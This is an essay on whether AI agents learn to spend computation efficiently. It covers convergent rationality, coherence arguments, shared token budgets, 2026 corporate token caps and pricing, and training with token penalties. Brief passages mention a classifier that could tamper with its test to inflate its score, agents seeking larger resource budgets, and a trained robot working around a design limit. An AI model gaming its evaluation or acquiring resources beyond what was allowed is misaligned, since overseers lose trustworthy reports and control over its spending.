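The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an AI system that can improve itself will try to be rational, because irrational choices waste resources it needs for its goals. His *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) gives the example of a system whose goals are to play both chess and checkers. Before each action it has to weigh one game against the other, and a utility function gives it a consistent way to do so. An agent with two bugs to fix and one token budget also has to weigh one task against the other.

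Omohundro (2013) extended the argument to limited computation in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*. Choosing the fully rational action by brute force takes on the order of N × Sᴺ × Aᴺ steps, where N is the number of moments at which the system acts, S the number of things it might observe at each and A the number of actions open to it. With ten of each, that is 10²¹ steps. He therefore describes "rationally shaped" systems, which approximate rational action as well as their computing resources allow, an idea very close to bounded optimality. As resources grow, he expects the best architecture to progress from fixed responses to learning, memory, deliberation, metareasoning and then self-improvement.

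Omohundro also predicts that weaker systems will be driven to increase their resources. An agent short of tokens can either use them better or try to get more, for instance by asking for a larger budget. Only the first response supports the forecast, and we can't tell from his argument which one an agent will prefer.

The machine-learning researcher David Krueger named the underlying idea in *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* (2019), and doubted it. His main example is a system trained to classify data as accurately as possible. If some of the data are ambiguous, no system can score 100% by classifying alone, but one that aimed to maximize its score could reach 100% by tampering with the test so that every item belonged to one class. In his experience, typical classifiers don't do this even when they can, and they get better at classifying without becoming more strategic about their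 score.

Krueger suspects that self-improvement has limits. He compares it to counting, where adding 1 repeatedly never reaches infinity. An agent may be able to correct only the faults that its current way of reasoning lets it recognize. For example, an agent that overestimates the benefit of spending tokens on each further check would use the same overestimate when it reviewed its habit of checking, and would conclude that the habit was sound. He adds that rationality is partly a design choice, since engineers can build agents that look only one step ahead.

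The discussion below Krueger's post contains contrary evidence. One commenter quotes OpenAI's account of a simulated robot whose controller had no memory. OpenAI believed the robot sometimes stored information in the position of its arms, which would mean that training had produced a way around a limit the design seemed to impose. Krueger himself thinks random variation and selection may push systems across boundaries that self-improvement cannot cross. If so, systems would cross them mainly through selection and training, and self-correction would add little.

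Another commenter, Abram Demski, argues that anyone worried about catastrophic risk should take convergent rationality seriously even at a probability of 1%. That is a reasonable policy for precautions, but a thesis that is only 1% likely can't support a forecast of an agent's token use, which will almost certainly have to be predicted some other way.

### Coherence arguments

People usually support Omohundro's view with coherence arguments. An agent whose choices are inconsistent will sometimes give up something it values and get nothing in return, so a sufficiently capable agent will make its choices consistent. For example, an agent might spend 1,000 tokens where they gain 1 point and withhold 1,000 tokens where they would gain 3. Moving the tokens would gain 2 more points with the same number of tokens, so an agent that noticed this and cared about points would move them.

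Shah objects that consistency alone rules out no behaviour, because every behaviour fits some utility function. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that the preferences an agent actually has are what matter, not those an observer could attribute to it. In her example, an assistant buys a gym membership for 5 dollars a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for 7, and then accepts a dollar off in exchange for going only in the evening. An observer could find a utility function that makes this sequence ideal. But if the assistant wants its user to have a good membership and more money, it has paid an extra dollar for morning classes that the user can no longer attend, and so has a reason to change.

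Grace calls this a force that makes coherent behaviour more likely without guaranteeing it, and she says its strength is unknown. She notes that humans still make well-known inconsistent choices after hundreds of thousands of years. She also says the force might act through the agent reforming itself, through the process that makes the agent, and through competition. These correspond closely to the three routes above.

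The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes an earlier step in the argument. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he examines the theorems that people cite for it and finds that none proves the claim. Under the best-known theorem, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, an agent maximizes expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. The theorem does not show that an agent who breaks an axiom will lose anything.

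Thornley concentrates on the axiom of completeness, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. A person choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may do neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it, but it doesn't. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. Such a person might trade the egg plus a dollar for the album, then the album for the egg alone, and lose a dollar. They can avoid this loss by never choosing an option that is worse than one they have already turned down. This policy never requires them to act against a preference, provided that their strict preferences are transitive, they know which trades are coming and they can predict their own later choices.

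Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses sequences of trades like this one to defend all four axioms as requirements of rationality. Thornley points out that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so his case for all four depends on it. *Let's look for coherence theorems*, a reply to Thornley, states the disputed claim precisely, proves it false in general and looks for weaker versions that might hold.

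An agent with incomplete preferences may have no exchange rate between one customer's repaired payment system and another customer's finished report. Coherence then doesn't determine how it should divide tokens between them, and many divisions are equally defensible. The coherence argument is much safer within a single task, because any agent that prefers to use fewer tokens does better by getting the same patch for half the tokens, even if its other preferences are incomplete.

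Coherence also takes computation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports the philosopher Christopher Cherniak's calculation that a full consistency check of only 140 logically independent beliefs would take a very fast supercomputer 20 billion years, because the number of cases has 43 digits. A bounded-optimal agent would therefore leave many of its inconsistencies alone and correct those whose harm to its performance outweighs the computation needed to find them.

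### Costs that the agent does not care about

A more serious weakness of the self-correction argument is that it assumes the agent's aims include the cost of waste. The leading example in Omohundro's 2013 essay is Iron Dome, the Israeli missile defence system. Each interception uses two missiles at 50,000 dollars apiece, so the system should ignore a cheap rocket that will land in an empty field. It can make this trade-off because its designers included the price of the missiles in its calculation. A system that aimed only to stop rockets would fire at all of them, and greater intelligence would make it more accurate without leading it to save missiles.

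Likewise, an agent that aims only to fix the double charge has no reason to save its user's money. If a further check raises the chance of a correct patch from 99.90% to 99.91%, a perfectly rational agent with that aim will run it, whatever the price. The user would consider this overthinking, but it serves the agent's aim, so further reflection won't lead the agent to stop. In a comment on Krueger's post, Shah argues that convergent rationality holds only to the extent that people build agents with goals in the first place. Similarly, an agent will be thrifty only if people include the cost in its aims, through instructions or training.

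An agent may still economize on whatever it needs for the task itself. If running out of tokens means failing, it has its own reason to ration them. The self-correction route therefore supports a narrower prediction than the full forecast. Agents should become careful with hard limits, such as a deadline or the room left in their history, sooner than with a bill that somebody else pays.

### Which tasks, and which best program?

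Even if all three routes work, it may be unclear what they converge on. *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems* (Das, 2006) supports bounded optimality as a goal for agent design but raises two objections to it.

Das first points out that the standard depends on an expected set of problems, which the theory doesn't specify. A coding agent might be best for the repairs in a public benchmark, those its maker's customers request, or those a single online shop will need next year, and these can require different habits. Das proposes judging agents on the problems they would face in actual use. For a general-purpose model, this means the whole mix. He notes that an agent that has to hold conversations, buy plane tickets and manage money with one set of resources may not be bounded-optimal for any of these tasks alone. So a specialized agent that beats a general model at repairs on the same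 hardware doesn't refute the forecast for the general model.

His second objection is that finding the best program is itself intractable. He imagines a learner called Mary, who has to make 100 yes-or-no predictions and finds out after each one whether she was right. She could use many good learning methods, and nobody can say which would score highest, even when her computing resources are stated exactly. If nobody can identify the best program for Mary, nobody can identify it for a frontier agent either, so developers can't train towards it.

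Das proposes to replace the best possible program with the best one known, meaning the one we would choose if we had to hand over control of our own behaviour in that domain. This makes the forecast testable, but the comparison can only show that an agent falls short and can't prove that it is optimal. The standard also rises as people invent better programs, so an agent that matches the best known stopping rule this year may fall behind next year without changing.

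### Dividing a shared budget

A shared budget offers a test that doesn't require anyone to know the price of computation. Give an agent several tasks and a fixed number of tokens B for all of them. Task i is worth vᵢ, and pᵢ(t) is its chance of success after t tokens. The agent wants the highest expected score:

Σ vᵢ × pᵢ(tᵢ), with Σ tᵢ = B

Suppose the agent moves one token from task j to task i. The score rises by about vᵢpᵢ′(tᵢ), where pᵢ′ is the increase in the chance of success from one more token, and falls by about vⱼpⱼ′(tⱼ). If the gain exceeds the loss, the move is worthwhile, and if it is smaller, the reverse move is. In the best division neither move helps, so every task that receives tokens must satisfy

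vᵢ × pᵢ′(tᵢ) = λ

A task's value times the increase in its chance of success from one more token is therefore the same for every task attempted. This common level, λ, is the shadow price, the value of one more token when the agent divides its budget optimally. If each token spent on a task adds less than the one before, a task whose first token is worth less than λ should get none.

Suppose an agent has 3,000 tokens to split between two tasks worth 10 and 2, and spending t tokens on either task gives a 1 − exp(−t/1000) chance of success. The rule requires 10 × exp(−t₁/1000) = 2 × exp(−t₂/1000), so t₁ must exceed t₂ by 1,000 × ln 5, or about 1,609 tokens. The best split is about 2,305 and 695, with an expected score of 10.0, against 9.3 for an equal split. The shadow price is about 0.001 per token, so another 100 tokens would add a little under 0.1 to the expected score.

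The next table repeats the calculation for other budgets and adds a plausible shortcut, dividing the tokens in proportion to value.

| Budget | Best split | Score of best split | Score in proportion to value | Score of equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 1,500 and 0 | 7.77 | 7.58 | 6.33 |
| 3,000 | 2,305 and 695 | 10.00 | 9.97 | 9.32 |
| 6,000 | 3,805 and 2,195 | 11.55 | 11.20 | 11.40 |

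At 3,000 tokens the shortcut is almost perfect, so an experiment with that budget alone could not distinguish an agent that balances marginal returns from one that follows a crude rule. At 6,000 tokens, the shortcut does worse than an equal split. A good experiment therefore varies the budget and records both the agent's score and how it divided its tokens. The experimenter also has to measure the success curves separately, by running each task many times under different limits. Because the agent cannot see those curves, a fair experiment compares its division with the best one that could be chosen from the information it had.

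In *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) derive the same rule for language models but find that returns often don't diminish from the start. They had a mathematics model write 50 answers to each problem from a 2024 competition and grouped the answers by length. Short answers almost always failed, and accuracy rose steeply beyond some minimum length, then levelled off or fell. Grouping answers by observed length gives only a rough idea of how a token limit would affect accuracy, since an answer may be long because the model had already gone wrong. Still, a minimum length is plausible for any task where a partial solution has no value.

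With such a minimum, equal marginal returns are no longer enough to identify the best allocation. Suppose two tasks are worth 10 each, neither has any chance of success before 2,000 tokens, and the chance after that is 1 − exp(−(t − 2000)/1000). With 3,000 tokens, an equal split satisfies the rule because one more token adds nothing to either task, but it scores zero, while giving everything to one task scores 6.3. Wan and colleagues therefore add a second condition, rational abandonment, under which a task should receive tokens only if its total expected value exceeds the shadow price of all the tokens it uses. They also claim that some shadow price always uses up the budget exactly, but this example is an exception. At a low price both tasks would receive more than 2,000 tokens, which exceeds the budget, and at a high price neither would receive any. The agent has to compare whole plans,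 including giving up on one task.

In their tests, a controller built on these rules got up to three times the accuracy of an equal split when tokens were scarce. This shows that dividing tokens well can improve accuracy. But the controller was a separate program that set each limit, so the tests don't show whether a model would divide its tokens that way by itself.

### Observable signatures

If the forecast is right, researchers should see the following patterns in agents whose tasks, values, prices and harness they have fixed beforehand.

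- **Price.** When tokens become more expensive, the agent uses fewer of them, and it first drops the steps that least often change the result.
- **Stakes.** When success is worth more, the agent works longer, by an amount that depends on the success curve. With the curve 1 − exp(−t/1000) and a fixed price, a tenfold rise in value should add about 2,300 tokens to a task that was already worth attempting. It should not multiply the total by ten.
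- **Difficulty.** Effort rises as tasks get harder and then falls, and the agent abandons hopeless tasks early.
- **Stopping.** Over many similar tasks, making the agent stop sooner loses more than it saves, and making it continue gains less than the extra tokens cost.
- **Shared budgets.** Moving a block of tokens from one task to another does not raise the expected score. When the budget changes, the split changes as the success curves require, so a fixed ratio is a bad sign.
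- **Other people's money.** The agent is as careful with a bill that its user pays as with a limit that would make it fail. If it respects only the limit, its aims probably leave out the bill.
- **Irrelevant changes.** Rewording a task, or listing the same tasks in a different order, leaves the number of tokens about the same.
- **New task mixes.** After the mix of tasks changes, the agent's habits change with it, given enough experience or a clear description of the new mix.
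- **No easy improvement.** Adding a simple rule to the harness, such as a cap on rechecking, does not raise the average score after token costs.
- **A working estimate.** This one applies only to the explicit forecast. Researchers can find the agent's estimate of what more thinking would gain, and when they alter that estimate, the agent stops earlier or later to match.

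## Whether the cost of computation reaches the people who build agents

Buyers can push agents towards the best use of computation only if someone pays for the waste, notices it and can make developers reduce it. During 2026 many large firms noticed their bills, but it is less clear that they can identify the waste in them.

### From leaderboards to caps

In the spring of 2026, some technology companies treated heavy token use as the mark of a good employee, a fad called tokenmaxxing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (2026), an Associated Press report, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said something was wrong if an engineer earning $500,000 wasn't using $250,000 worth of tokens, and Meta ran an internal competition that rewarded token use. An employee in such a competition has a reason to prefer an agent that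 uses more tokens than the task needs.

The fashion had reversed by June, when Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping staff use of AI and Amazon had scrapped its leaderboard (Constantin, *Tokenminimizing*, 2026). Uber set its limit at $1,500 a month per employee after an executive remarked that the productivity gains were unclear relative to the cost, according to *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026). In October Apple cut the daily limit for some engineers from $300 to $200, according to unnamed employees cited in *Apple lowers internal AI usage budgets in move to reduce spending* (Gurman). Apple declined to comment.

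Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain & Company, told the Associated Press that token costs at the big businesses her firm advises had been doubling almost every other month. She gave the example of 20,000 developers costing $200 each, or $4 million in total, per month. To a single developer, $200 may be less than a day's pay, so the manager who answers for the whole bill has a much stronger reason to look for waste than the person who runs the agent. Some firms are trying to make the people who run agents share responsibility for the bill. Accenture now pays for only $29 of Claude use per employee each month and charges the rest to individual projects or teams, according to Infobae's *Apple recorta el gasto en IA de sus ingenieros* (2026).

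Caps are a crude way to control spending, though. eWeek's *Apple Reportedly Cuts Engineers’ AI Spending Cap by 33%* points out that lowering the limit to $200 a day saves nothing on an engineer who spends $150, and some Apple employees told Gurman that few colleagues reached the old limit. A cap also doesn't distinguish useful tokens from useless ones. At the advertising agency Roast, a cap led some staff to stop using AI for repetitive tasks better suited to ordinary software, according to Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping*. That saves money without improving any agent's reasoning. Wang similarly complained that companies use an expensive Claude Opus model for everything, including emails, and said her clients want to route easy requests to cheaper models.

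The retreat from tokenmaxxing is therefore good evidence that the cost reaches buyers. It is weaker evidence that buyers are choosing agents by how they spend computation, because so far buyers have mostly given agents fewer tasks and switched to cheaper models.

### Price per token and cost per task

The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens, and only the number of tokens depends on how the agent thinks. Price and token count can move in opposite directions. In a table compiled by the investor Tom Tunguz, Claude Opus 4.5 used 76% fewer tokens per task than a Sonnet model but cost 67% more per token, so the task cost about 60% less. The token count can also rise without any change in the agent's thinking, because a new tokenizer, the software that breaks text into tokens, can split the same text into more of them. Tunguz attributes a 47% rise between Opus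 4.6 and Opus 4.7 to such a change.

Prices have fallen fast for any fixed level of ability. Ben Cottier, a researcher at the non-profit Epoch AI, put the fall in the cost of running models at a factor of ten each year, according to Mint's *Cutting-edge AI was supposed to get cheaper. It's more expensive than ever* (August 2025). Competition helped. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that reasoning models went from 83 times the price of other models to about half of it within two quarters, and credits DeepSeek-R1. Over the same period, tasks grew longer. Mint estimates that a simple question takes 50 to 500 tokens, while an agent's workflow can take a million or more.

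*Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about analogue circuits, found both trends in the same set of questions. The cost of reaching a given score has fallen sharply, and models can now reliably answer nearly two-thirds of the questions for about a cent each. But the cost of a fully correct answer to any single question has risen, because the length of answers grew faster than the price of tokens fell. A score of about 88% costs less than $3 for 150 answers and about 95% costs $8, while the last 3.5 points cost another $20. Gemini 4 Carbon, which ranks first, writes about 3.5 times as many tokens per answer as Gemini 4 Argon, at the same price per token. A developer who wants to rank first on accuracy has reason to pay for those extra points whatever they cost.

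Wasted computation also costs less as prices fall. In the earlier example, a bug is worth $10 to fix, and t tokens give a 1 − exp(−t/1000) chance of fixing it. Suppose an agent always stops after 9,000 tokens.

| Price per million tokens | Best stopping point | Loss from stopping at 9,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | 5,520 tokens | 10 cents |
| $4 | 7,820 tokens | 0.2 cents |

When the price of computation falls to a tenth, the best stopping point moves up by 2,300 tokens, so the forecast predicts some growth in reasoning traces. The loss from tokens still spent beyond that point falls about fiftyfold, from about $100,000 to about $1,900 over a million such tasks, which is hardly enough to pay an engineer to investigate.

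### What sellers gain from length

A company that charges by the token earns more when its model writes more, provided its customers stay. A company that charges a flat subscription pays for the extra tokens itself. The next table uses invented numbers. Serving a million tokens costs the seller $15, the list price is $40 per million tokens, and the developer has found a way to cut the average task from 100,000 tokens to 80,000 with no loss of quality.

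| Arrangement | Seller's profit before | Seller's profit after |
|---|---|---|
| Charge per token, profit on one task | $2.50 | $2.00 |
| Flat fee of $200 a month, subscriber runs 60 tasks | $110 | $128 |
| Charge per token, chips always busy, profit on a billion tokens | $25,000 | $25,000 |

The seller in the first row needs 25% more tasks to earn as much as before, or it could raise its price to $50 per million tokens. The customer would still pay $4 for the task and the seller would earn $2.80, but only customers who compare the cost of whole tasks would accept this, because the list price would be 25% higher. OpenAI evidently thinks some customers do compare, since it advertised GPT-6.2 Astra's lower token count. The seller in the last row has more demand than chips. It loses no income when tasks use fewer tokens, because other customers are waiting to buy the tokens it frees up. A shortage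 of computing capacity therefore reduces a seller's incentive to use more tokens than a task needs.

Flat fees have already caused trouble for sellers. In 2025 Anthropic offered Claude Code for $200 a month, and the top user on a public leaderboard used nearly 11 billion tokens, worth almost $35,000, according to Liberal.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Anthropic kept the price and introduced weekly limits. A seller charging a flat fee has a strong incentive to cut wasted thinking, but it gains just as much from cutting useful thinking whose loss subscribers won't notice, so it tends to provide too little computation. Charging by the token has the opposite effect. Competition corrects either error only as far as customers can detect it.

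The companies that make harnesses may bear the cost most directly. A company that buys tokens and resells the work for a fixed subscription pays for every unnecessary file its agent reads, and it can add a stopping rule within days. But it can also pass the cost on to its users. Mint reports that the coding services Cursor and Replit both changed their pricing in 2025, and Replit named its new scheme after effort. A company has less reason to reduce its agent's effort when users pay for that effort.

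Charging by the token doesn't necessarily lead developers to build long-winded models. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that open-weight models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, and up to 10 times as many on simple knowledge questions. Nous Research attributes this to closed developers optimizing for fewer tokens to cut costs. This is plausible, since a closed developer runs its own model and pays for the chips, while an open-weight developer leaves much of that expense to others. The comparison covers models from around the time of Grok 4, so it may not hold for current ones.

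### When the cheaper model costs more

A buyer trying to save money may still choose the more expensive model. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 8 reasoning models on 12 tasks, including competition mathematics, science questions, programming and work by agents. In 32% of the 336 comparisons (28 pairs of models on each of 12 tasks), the model with the lower list price cost more in total. For example, Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 80% below GPT-5.4's, but its total bill was 38% higher. On the same query, one model could use ten times as many thinking tokens as another, or take ten times as many turns.

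In an earlier version of the study, with nine tasks, Chen and colleagues found that thinking tokens caused most of the reversals. When they recalculated every bill as if those tokens were free, the average number of reversals per task fell from 6.1 to 1.8. On one lottery problem, GPT-5.2 used 461 thinking tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749. Both models answered correctly, but Gemini cost 2.5 times as much despite its lower list price.

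A reversal does not prove waste, because the study analyses cost separately from quality, as Moon (2026) notes in *The Price of Thinking*, and the model with the larger bill may have answered more questions correctly. The models also ran with different settings. The study's most striking figure is a 28-fold gap between the bills for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, but Haiku ran with extended thinking switched off. Gemini 3 Flash's bill on the same task was 6.2 times that of GPT-5.2, which did reason. The study does establish that list prices are a poor way to choose an economical model.

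Trying each model once is not much better. Chen and colleagues ran problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, six times on each of three models. On average, the longest run used 2.6 times as many thinking tokens as the shortest, and in the most extreme case 9.7 times as many. The standard deviation across runs of the same problem averaged 29% of the mean. At that level of variation, a buyer would need about 130 runs at each of two settings to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference in cost at the usual 5% significance level. For some models and tasks, the standard deviation of cost across different queries was more than twice the mean. To detect the same difference using separate samples of such queries, the buyer would need over 6,000 runs at each setting, though running the same queries at both settings would reduce this number.

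### A service buyers cannot judge

Economists call something a credence good if the buyer cannot judge its worth even after receiving it. After a car repair, for example, the driver can tell that the car works again but not whether it needed the new gearbox. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, argue that reasoning effort is also a credence good. The owner of the online shop can see that the double charge is gone. To learn whether the agent needed high effort to remove it, the owner would have to run the whole job again at a lower level, which is rarely worth the expense. Sun and colleagues paid for such reruns and found that higher effort often increased the cost of tasks that low effort already solved. Several of them work for Together AI, a company that sells access to models.

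Seeing the hidden reasoning trace would not fully solve this problem. Sun and colleagues want providers to make reasoning charges verifiable, which would help against false billing, but they point out that correctly billed computation can still be unnecessary. A customer who read all 20,000 tokens of a trace might learn that the model had checked its patch six times, but not whether the patch was already right after the first check.

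Developers can't be sure what they are buying even when they know the name of the effort level. Moon ran Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 AIME problems, five times each with high effort requested explicitly and five times each with the setting left out. High is that model's default, so the requests should have been equivalent, but the explicit ones cost 8.0 cents on average and the others 7.0. Accuracy was 92.7% with the explicit setting and 91.3% without it. That difference could easily be chance, though the results are also consistent with a benefit of up to 4.7 points. Moon sent the explicit request first in every pair, which may have contributed to the difference in cost.

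Buyers choose among credence goods by what they can observe, which here means the result, the total bill and the wait. Extra thinking that raises the success rate even slightly improves the result, and it looks like diligence. A developer who removes unnecessary tokens gets little credit from customers who cannot tell them from necessary ones. If the developer removes too many, customers will probably blame the failures on the model's ability.

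Because users dislike waiting, developers have a reason to keep an agent's output short even if nobody audits its traces. Sun and colleagues include the user's time in the cost of a task, valued at the average American wage of $33.54 an hour. At an assumed 50 tokens per second, a million output tokens take 5.6 hours to generate. That adds $186 in waiting time to the $40 the tokens cost at GPT-6.2 Astra's list price. This assumes that the user does nothing else in the meantime. Someone who leaves an agent running overnight hardly notices the delay, so the pressure to keep output short is weakest on long unattended jobs, where an agent has the most opportunity to waste tokens.

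The comparison with car repair also has limits, because a driver rarely has a thousand identical cars, while a large firm may have thousands of similar software repairs, with tests that show which ones succeeded. The firm can run half of them at low effort and compare the average results of the two halves. It can then choose a better setting without knowing whether any particular run needed all the tokens it used.

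### What buyers can and cannot correct

Buyers can act on large differences in the cost of whole tasks, at least where someone measures the results. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests how well models plan changes to a company. OpenAI's Sol cost $2.47 per run and its plans had a mean decision value of 6.5%, while Astra cost $14.00 per run and its plans averaged 6.8%. Fable, the most expensive model, came fourth. Buyers can tell that Astra's extra 0.3 points are expensive without reading a reasoning trace. They need to measure cheaper models too, because Gemini Flash cost about as much as Sol and its plans added almost no value. Spending caps will also expose an agent that loops all night, and a manager can easily stop staff from using the most expensive model for emails.

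Smaller savings are harder to find because a buyer has to check that quality hasn't dropped. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of tasks and a shorter reasoning trace would lower that to 89%. To have the same 80% chance of detecting the drop, the buyer would need to run nearly 15,000 tasks at each setting. If a failure costs $10, the extra failures cost an average of 10 cents per task, which could exceed the saving in tokens. A small customer who can't run this test might reasonably leave the effort setting where it is.

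Buyers can see almost nothing of how an agent divides its computation within a run. If the agent uses most of its tokens refining a fix for the wrong fault, the buyer sees a normal bill and a failed repair, and will probably conclude that the bug was hard. An agent that omits a rarely needed safety check will look economical to nearly all its users. Market pressure can therefore lower the average bill while leaving agents poor at choosing what to think about.

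The developer can find this kind of waste more easily than its customers can, because it can read the hidden traces and rerun the same tasks thousands of times at different lengths. It has the clearest reason to look when it pays for the tokens itself, under flat subscriptions or when chips are short. It can then act on what it finds by penalizing token use during training.

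## How training can teach a model when to think

A developer that penalizes token use has to choose the size of the penalty, and training then has to teach the model good judgement about when to think, not merely to write less. If the penalty equals the price of computation, the best possible result of training is, almost by definition, a bounded-optimal agent. Only experiments can show how close real training comes to that result, and most so far have used small models and problems with checkable answers.

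### Why a price on tokens has the right solution

Let R be the reward for the result of a task, T the number of tokens the model uses on it, and λ the price of one token in the same units as R. Training searches for the policy π, meaning the model's whole way of responding to tasks, with the highest value of

J(π) = E[R − λT]

The average runs over the training tasks and over the randomness in the model's responses.

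Under Russell and Subramanian's definition, a bounded-optimal program is also the one with the highest average score. If we treat the harness as part of the machine, the network's parameters as the program, the training tasks as the environments, and R − λT as the utility function, then each program's value is exactly J for the policy it produces. The policy that maximizes J is therefore bounded-optimal for those tasks and that value of λ.

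The argument shows which reward to use to train this policy, which may be no more than a fixed habit. It also shows that rewarding correctness alone, or adding an arbitrary bonus for short answers, will generally make a different policy optimal. It doesn't show that training will find the intended policy.

A developer may have a budget and no obvious price. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, show how to get from one to the other. In their setting, a model can answer a question several times and take a majority vote. The aim is to choose the number of answers b for each question x so that average accuracy is as high as possible while the average cost stays within the budget. Attaching a price λ to the cost C(b) splits this into a separate problem for each question, which is to find the b with the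 highest value of

Acc(x, b) − λC(b)

Here λ is the shadow price. Raising it never increases total computation, so a simple search finds the value that fits the budget. This method does not give the exact solution when two tasks are identical and the budget covers only one, contrary to Zhai and colleagues' claim that it is always exact and a similar claim by Wan and colleagues. With thousands of varied questions, the error is negligible.

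The formula requires the accuracy at every b, which nobody knows before running the model. Zhai and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier to predict the best b from 16 features of the question, such as its length and a rough estimate of the model's uncertainty. They tested it with DeepSeek-V3 on 200 competition mathematics problems, with a budget that averaged two answers per question. The classifier's choices gave 56.2% accuracy, compared with 57.1% for the ideal allocation and 51.7% for giving every question two answers. Two answers per question is a weak baseline, because two votes can't settle a disagreement, and single answers did just as well. The ideal allocation gave one answer each to easy questions and to those too hard for the model, and spent the rest on the questions in between.

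The classifier's results varied by a tenth of a point or less across three random splits of the data. That is too little variation for a test on 40 held-out questions, so the results probably include questions the classifier was trained on. In a separate comparison on pooled data, the classifier made the ideal choice 82% of the time, and its accuracy was 1.9 points below the ideal. The language model learned nothing in this experiment, since the classifier made all the decisions.

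### What separates a trained model from the ideal

Training may not reach the best policy. Zhai and colleagues prove that if a policy departs from the ideal on a fraction ε of tasks, and no single departure loses more than M, the average loss is at most εM. For example, a model that misjudges one task in ten, and loses at most 50 cents each time, loses at most 5 cents per task on average. Reinforcement learning can leave such errors in place because it strengthens only what the model tries. If the model never reads both payment logs when it works on the double-charge bug, training cannot reward it for doing so, however useful reading both would be.

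A model can also face a different mix of tasks in deployment than in training. In the earlier example, where success is worth 10 points and d measures difficulty, a model trained only on tasks with d = 1,000 learns to stop at about 2,303 tokens. If it also stops there on tasks with d = 3,000, it nets 3.06 points per task, compared with 3.39 at the best stopping point of 3,612 tokens.

The third gap appears when λ differs from the user's price. For the earlier 10-dollar bug, the best policy at 40 dollars per million tokens stops at about 5,520 tokens. If the user also waits for the answer, the earlier estimate of waiting time raises the price to about 226 dollars per million, and the best stopping point falls to 3,790. Even if training worked perfectly, a model trained at the lower price would be bounded-optimal for a user who doesn't wait, and would lose this user about 21 cents per bug.

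### When there is a limit but no price

If λ is zero, J no longer depends on length, so any increase in accuracy, however small, justifies using every token up to the limit. In the 10-dollar bug example, a model with λ at zero and a limit of 20,000 tokens would use all 20,000. The tokens beyond 5,520 would add 4 cents to the expected value of repairs and cost 58 cents.

A token limit shared across several tasks works differently, because it creates a shadow price even though nobody charges for tokens. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on exams of three mathematics problems with a limit of 1,024 tokens per exam. The model sees all three problems before it starts, but it has to answer them in order and can't go back. "Medium" exams mix the difficulties, while "Hard" exams put the harder problems first, so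 a model that works steadily through them may run out of tokens before it reaches the easier ones.

Rewarding only correct answers raised the model's average score on Medium papers from 0.60 to 1.18 out of 3 under the 1,024-token limit. But what the model learned was partly specific to that limit. When Zhao and colleagues tested the same model with 512 tokens, it scored only 0.51 on Hard papers.

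Their full method did much better there. The model first learned to write a label before each problem predicting the length of its answer: under 256 tokens, 256 to 512, over 512, or skip. The training labels came from its own earlier attempts, with "skip" for problems it had failed every time. The model then went through reinforcement learning on whole papers, where an answer scored a point only if it was correct and its length matched the prediction. The score on Hard papers with 512 tokens rose from 0.15 to 0.93. DeepSeek-V3.2, a model more than 400 times larger, scored 0.49 on them when told to budget its tokens. But at the training limit of 1,024 tokens, the plain reward for correct answers did slightly better than the full method, so the predictions helped mainly when the token limit was lower than in training.

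Part of the improvement came from better answering, since the trained model earned 38% of the marks on Hard papers and the original model 21% even with an ample 4,096 tokens. Cutting the limit to 512 reduced the trained model's share to 31% and the original model's to 5%, which is good evidence that the trained model also learned to ration its tokens. The reward still differs slightly from the one in the derivation because it favours predictable lengths over short ones. A model that predicts a long answer and finishes early loses its point.

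### Rewarding the value of computation

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, put a price on the reasoning trace itself. One of them, Thomas Griffiths, also worked on resource rationality and on learning to select computations, and their reward adapts Russell and Wefald's value of computation. For a question x with correct answer y, a trace z of length l(z) receives

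reward = log P(y | x, z) − log P(y | x) − γ × l(z)

The first two terms measure how much the trace raises the model's probability of the correct answer, and γ is the penalty per token. The score uses the model's own probabilities, so no second model has to judge the trace.

Training then uses expert iteration, in which a model learns from the best of its own attempts. For each question, the model writes four traces. The procedure scores them and discards every trace that scores below the average for that question. It can also discard traces that lead to wrong answers. The original model then trains on the remaining traces, the improved model writes new ones, and the cycle repeats five times. The following example shows one question with invented numbers and γ = 0.1, the value that De Sabbata and colleagues used.

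| Trace | Gain in log-probability | Tokens | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 20 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| B | 3.2 | 40 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| C | 1.0 | 10 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| D | 3.0 | 60 | −3.0 | −2.3 |

The procedure keeps A and C. It discards B, the most helpful trace, because its small extra gain doesn't pay for another 20 tokens.

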